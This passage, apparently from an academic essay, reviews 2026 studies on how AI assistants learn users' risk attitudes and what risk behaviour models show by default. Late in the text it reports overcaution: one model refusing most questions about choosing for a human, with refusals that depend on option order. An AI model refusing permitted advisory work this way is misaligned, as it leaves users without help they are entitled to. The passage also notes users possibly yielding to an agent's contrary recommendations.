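Clatterbuck and colleagues consider three ways to fit an assistant to its user's attitude to risk. Developers can train it to imitate her behaviour, tell it about her attitude in words, or build a model of her preferences from her choices. One way to build the model is to ask her to choose between lotteries, as economists do, but Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that hypothetical choices don't predict actual ones, and that different methods of asking give inconsistent answers. They think people's track records and descriptions of their general attitude to risk are more reliable. Because this information is coarse, they suggest that matching users to a few preset risk classes may work better than trying to learn each user's attitude.

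Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared instructions with past choices in an experiment that paid participants according to the choices made. Each of the 267 participants chose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. They then chose between 13 new pairs, which let the researchers check how often AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 predicted their choices correctly:

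| What the agent knew about the participant | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two choices between easy pairs | 68% |
| The participant's own instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from the 13 earlier choices | 73% |
| All 13 earlier choices | 74% |

The agent could learn as much from two choices as from the participant's instructions, if the choices came from hard pairs or from pairs designed to reveal preferences like Allais's. The problem seems to be that people struggle to put their attitudes into words, since an AI that saw the same 13 choices wrote better instructions than the participants did.

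However, even an agent that knew 13 of a person's earlier choices was only nine percentage points more accurate than one with no information. Some of the new pairs were easy because one lottery was plainly better, and on the rest this agent was right about 70% of the time. A standard economic model fitted to the same choices did about as well overall, at 75%, so a more capable AI might not have learned much more from them. The choices are useful evidence about someone's attitude to risk, but they are far from enough for knowledge of it. Under a strict reading of the Risk Principle, an assistant with this much evidence would still have to use the cautious default.

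Participants whose choices departed from expected utility more often were harder to predict, especially from their own instructions. A risk-neutral guess is likely to be wrong for these people, so the assistant has the most to learn about them. Participants also had trouble telling which kind of information served them better. When one agent predicted a participant's choices better than the other, the participant picked the better agent only 56% of the time, a result that could be due to chance.

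These results are compatible with Clatterbuck and colleagues' doubts about lotteries. Ellis and Huang showed that choices between lotteries predict choices between similar lotteries. That doesn't mean they predict whether someone would buy a flexible ticket, let alone which operation she would choose. Someone's past ticket purchases seem a better basis for booking the next one.

Sometimes a user's instructions conflict with her past choices. Ellis and Huang gave an agent both and found that Claude followed the instructions in 67% of conflicts, compared with 49% for GPT-5.4. If a principal's instructions bind her proxy and her past choices are only evidence of what she wants, Claude's behaviour is closer to deference than GPT-5.4's. But people write instructions badly, so for an important choice the assistant should point out the conflict and ask her.

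Instructions about risk can also affect choices where attitude to risk should make no difference. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so it is best to bid exactly what the item is worth to you, however you feel about risk. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) reports that AI models told to be risk-averse bid 4.71 too little on average, compared with 2.67 too little without the instruction. Telling Claude to be risk-seeking led it to bid 8.40 too much. An assistant told to be cautious could therefore lose an auction its user should have won, without protecting her from any risk.

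Asking a user about a particular choice avoids these problems, but how the assistant asks can influence the answer. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026) asked 15 people aged over 40 to train an AI agent to decide for them if they became too ill to do so. The agent used GPT-4o, an older model. In each of five imaginary situations, participants first decided whether they would want doctors to try to restart their heart, then read the agent's recommendation and reasons.

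Participants agreed with 65 of the agent's 75 recommendations (87%), but in nine of these cases the agent had recommended the opposite of what the participant had just chosen. Its recommendations matched people's own decisions only about three-quarters of the time. The agent's reasons may have helped some participants think, or the participants may have just given way to it. To learn what its user thinks, an assistant should therefore ask before it recommends anything. The participants told the agent how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life, but not what odds they would accept, so the study is better evidence about learning people's values than about learning their attitudes to risk. Some participants wanted such an agent to defend their wishes if relatives disagreed, and others wanted a human to approve its decisions.

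### What models do without instructions

Users who don't mention risk get whatever attitude the model's training has given it. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, measured this attitude in nine models. They offered each one a choice between a certain number of tokens and a coin flip that paid either 20 tokens or nothing, and found the certain amount at which it stopped preferring the coin flip. A risk-neutral model switches at about 9.5, since the offers go up one token at a time. In some trials the models chose for themselves, and in others they had to estimate what an unspecified human would prefer:

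| Model | Switching point for itself | Switching point for a human |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.6 | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.5 | 8.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| The other five, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.5 to 10.4 | 9.5 to 9.6 |

None of these models follows the cautious default. A person at the five-to-one limit would value the coin flip at 3.3 tokens, so a proxy using that attitude would take any certain amount above 3.3. A mildly risk-averse person, with r(p) = p^1.3, would value it at 8.1. The most cautious models therefore treat an unknown human as mildly risk-averse, and the rest treat her as risk-neutral. This is closer to guessing a typical person's attitude, or to choosing the option with the best average outcome, than to Buchak's rule.

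Most of the leading models became more cautious as the stakes grew. In another test, the gamble paid either half or one and a half times its average, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at $10, but at $10 million it would give up about 8% of the average to avoid the gamble. Over the same range, that share rose from about 5% to 15% for Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and from 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5. Two smaller models stayed close to risk-neutral throughout. Someone at the five-to-one limit would give up 33% at any stake.

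That pattern fits the idea that caution over a ticket is harder to justify than caution over a pension. But the models may simply treat each extra dollar as worth less once a person has several million. Mikaelson and colleagues didn't try to separate attitudes to risk from how much the money is worth to the person, and an assistant that confuses the two will misjudge users who can afford a loss but hate uncertainty.

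In more realistic scenarios, most of the models compared were risk-neutral almost every time. Claude Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of the thirteen scenarios, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were strongly risk-averse in only one, about investing teachers' pensions. In one answer, Opus 5 rejected the riskier fund partly because its "beneficiaries did not consent" to the risk, which is close to Buchak's reason for caution. But a model's explanation isn't a reliable guide to what produced its answer.

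Older models were often more cautious. The full-size GPT-4.1 valued the coin flip at 7.6 tokens, compared with 9.3 for GPT-5.1 and 9.5 for GPT-5.6. Mikaelson and colleagues examined the reasoning behind the choices and found that older models usually worked out the averages correctly but then chose differently because of details of the situation. Newer models more often based the choice directly on the numbers. This makes them more predictable, but a user might want her assistant to consider details such as a legal duty or a payment she can't afford.

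Sensitivity to context can also make a model erratic. Opus 5's switching point moved by almost 1.5 tokens depending on whether the researchers presented the offers together or one at a time, while GPT-5.6 Sol's didn't move at all. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer so often that the researchers left it out of their main comparison. It refused 69% of the questions about choosing tokens for a human. On a question about its own autonomy, it refused 89% of the time if the gamble came first and 1% if the certain option did. Refusing to advise someone you don't know can protect them, but not if the refusal depends on the order of the options.

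The benchmark used only even odds, so it doesn't test how these models treat rare disasters, where reasonable cautious people disagree most. A travel assistant faces this kind of risk when it books a tight connection that would occasionally leave its user stranded overnight. Models may also choose differently with a user's credit card than they do with imaginary sums.
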